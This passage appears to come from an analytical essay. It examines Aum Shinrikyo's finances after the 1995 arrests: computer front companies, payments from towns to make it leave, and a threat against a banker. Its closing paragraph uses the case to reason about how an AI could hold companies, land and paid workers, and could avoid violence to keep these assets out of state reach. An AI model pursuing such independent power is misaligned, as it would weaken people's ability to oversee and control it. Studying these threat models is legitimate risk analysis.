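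Aum survived the arrests and bankruptcy. In October 1995 the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* reported that Aum still had substantial assets and thousands of devotees. It later returned to the computer trade. Mainichi's *Aum's computer firms bankrolling cult* describes two front companies at the centre of its retail and wholesale business. A tiny shop in Tokyo, crowded with customers, sold parts for about 20% less than the market price. The authorities had identified the companies and tax inspectors were investigating, but the trade had not yet stopped.

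Aum's presence did give it some leverage, because towns would pay to keep it away. In 1994 the village of Namino agreed to pay ¥920 million to make the group leave land it had bought there. Years later, *Japanese buy up land to keep feared sect out* reported that one town had paid $139,000 for Aum's rights to some land and a hotel, and another had paid $162,000 to buy a printing plant that the group was leasing. A lawyer for victims warned that Aum was using such payments to buy more property. But each payment also removed the group from the place where it had this leverage.

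Fear of Aum gave the group little leverage over one bank. After Aum renamed itself Aleph in 2000, the bank refused to open an account in the new name because the paperwork was insufficient. CESNUR's *Aum Shinri-kyo and Related Controversies* reports that police arrested the group's finance chief for threatening a banker over the refusal. The group had also closed its computer shops and planned to create new companies from them.

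Aum did best on the fourth test, since many members stayed loyal even after the arrests. It failed the other tests that mattered most, because outsiders could do without everything it sold and the state could seize its property. An AI that relied on paid workers would probably have less loyalty from them. But Aum's violence forced the police to act, and an AI that avoided violence might keep its companies and land for much longer, even if they gave it no more leverage than Aum had.
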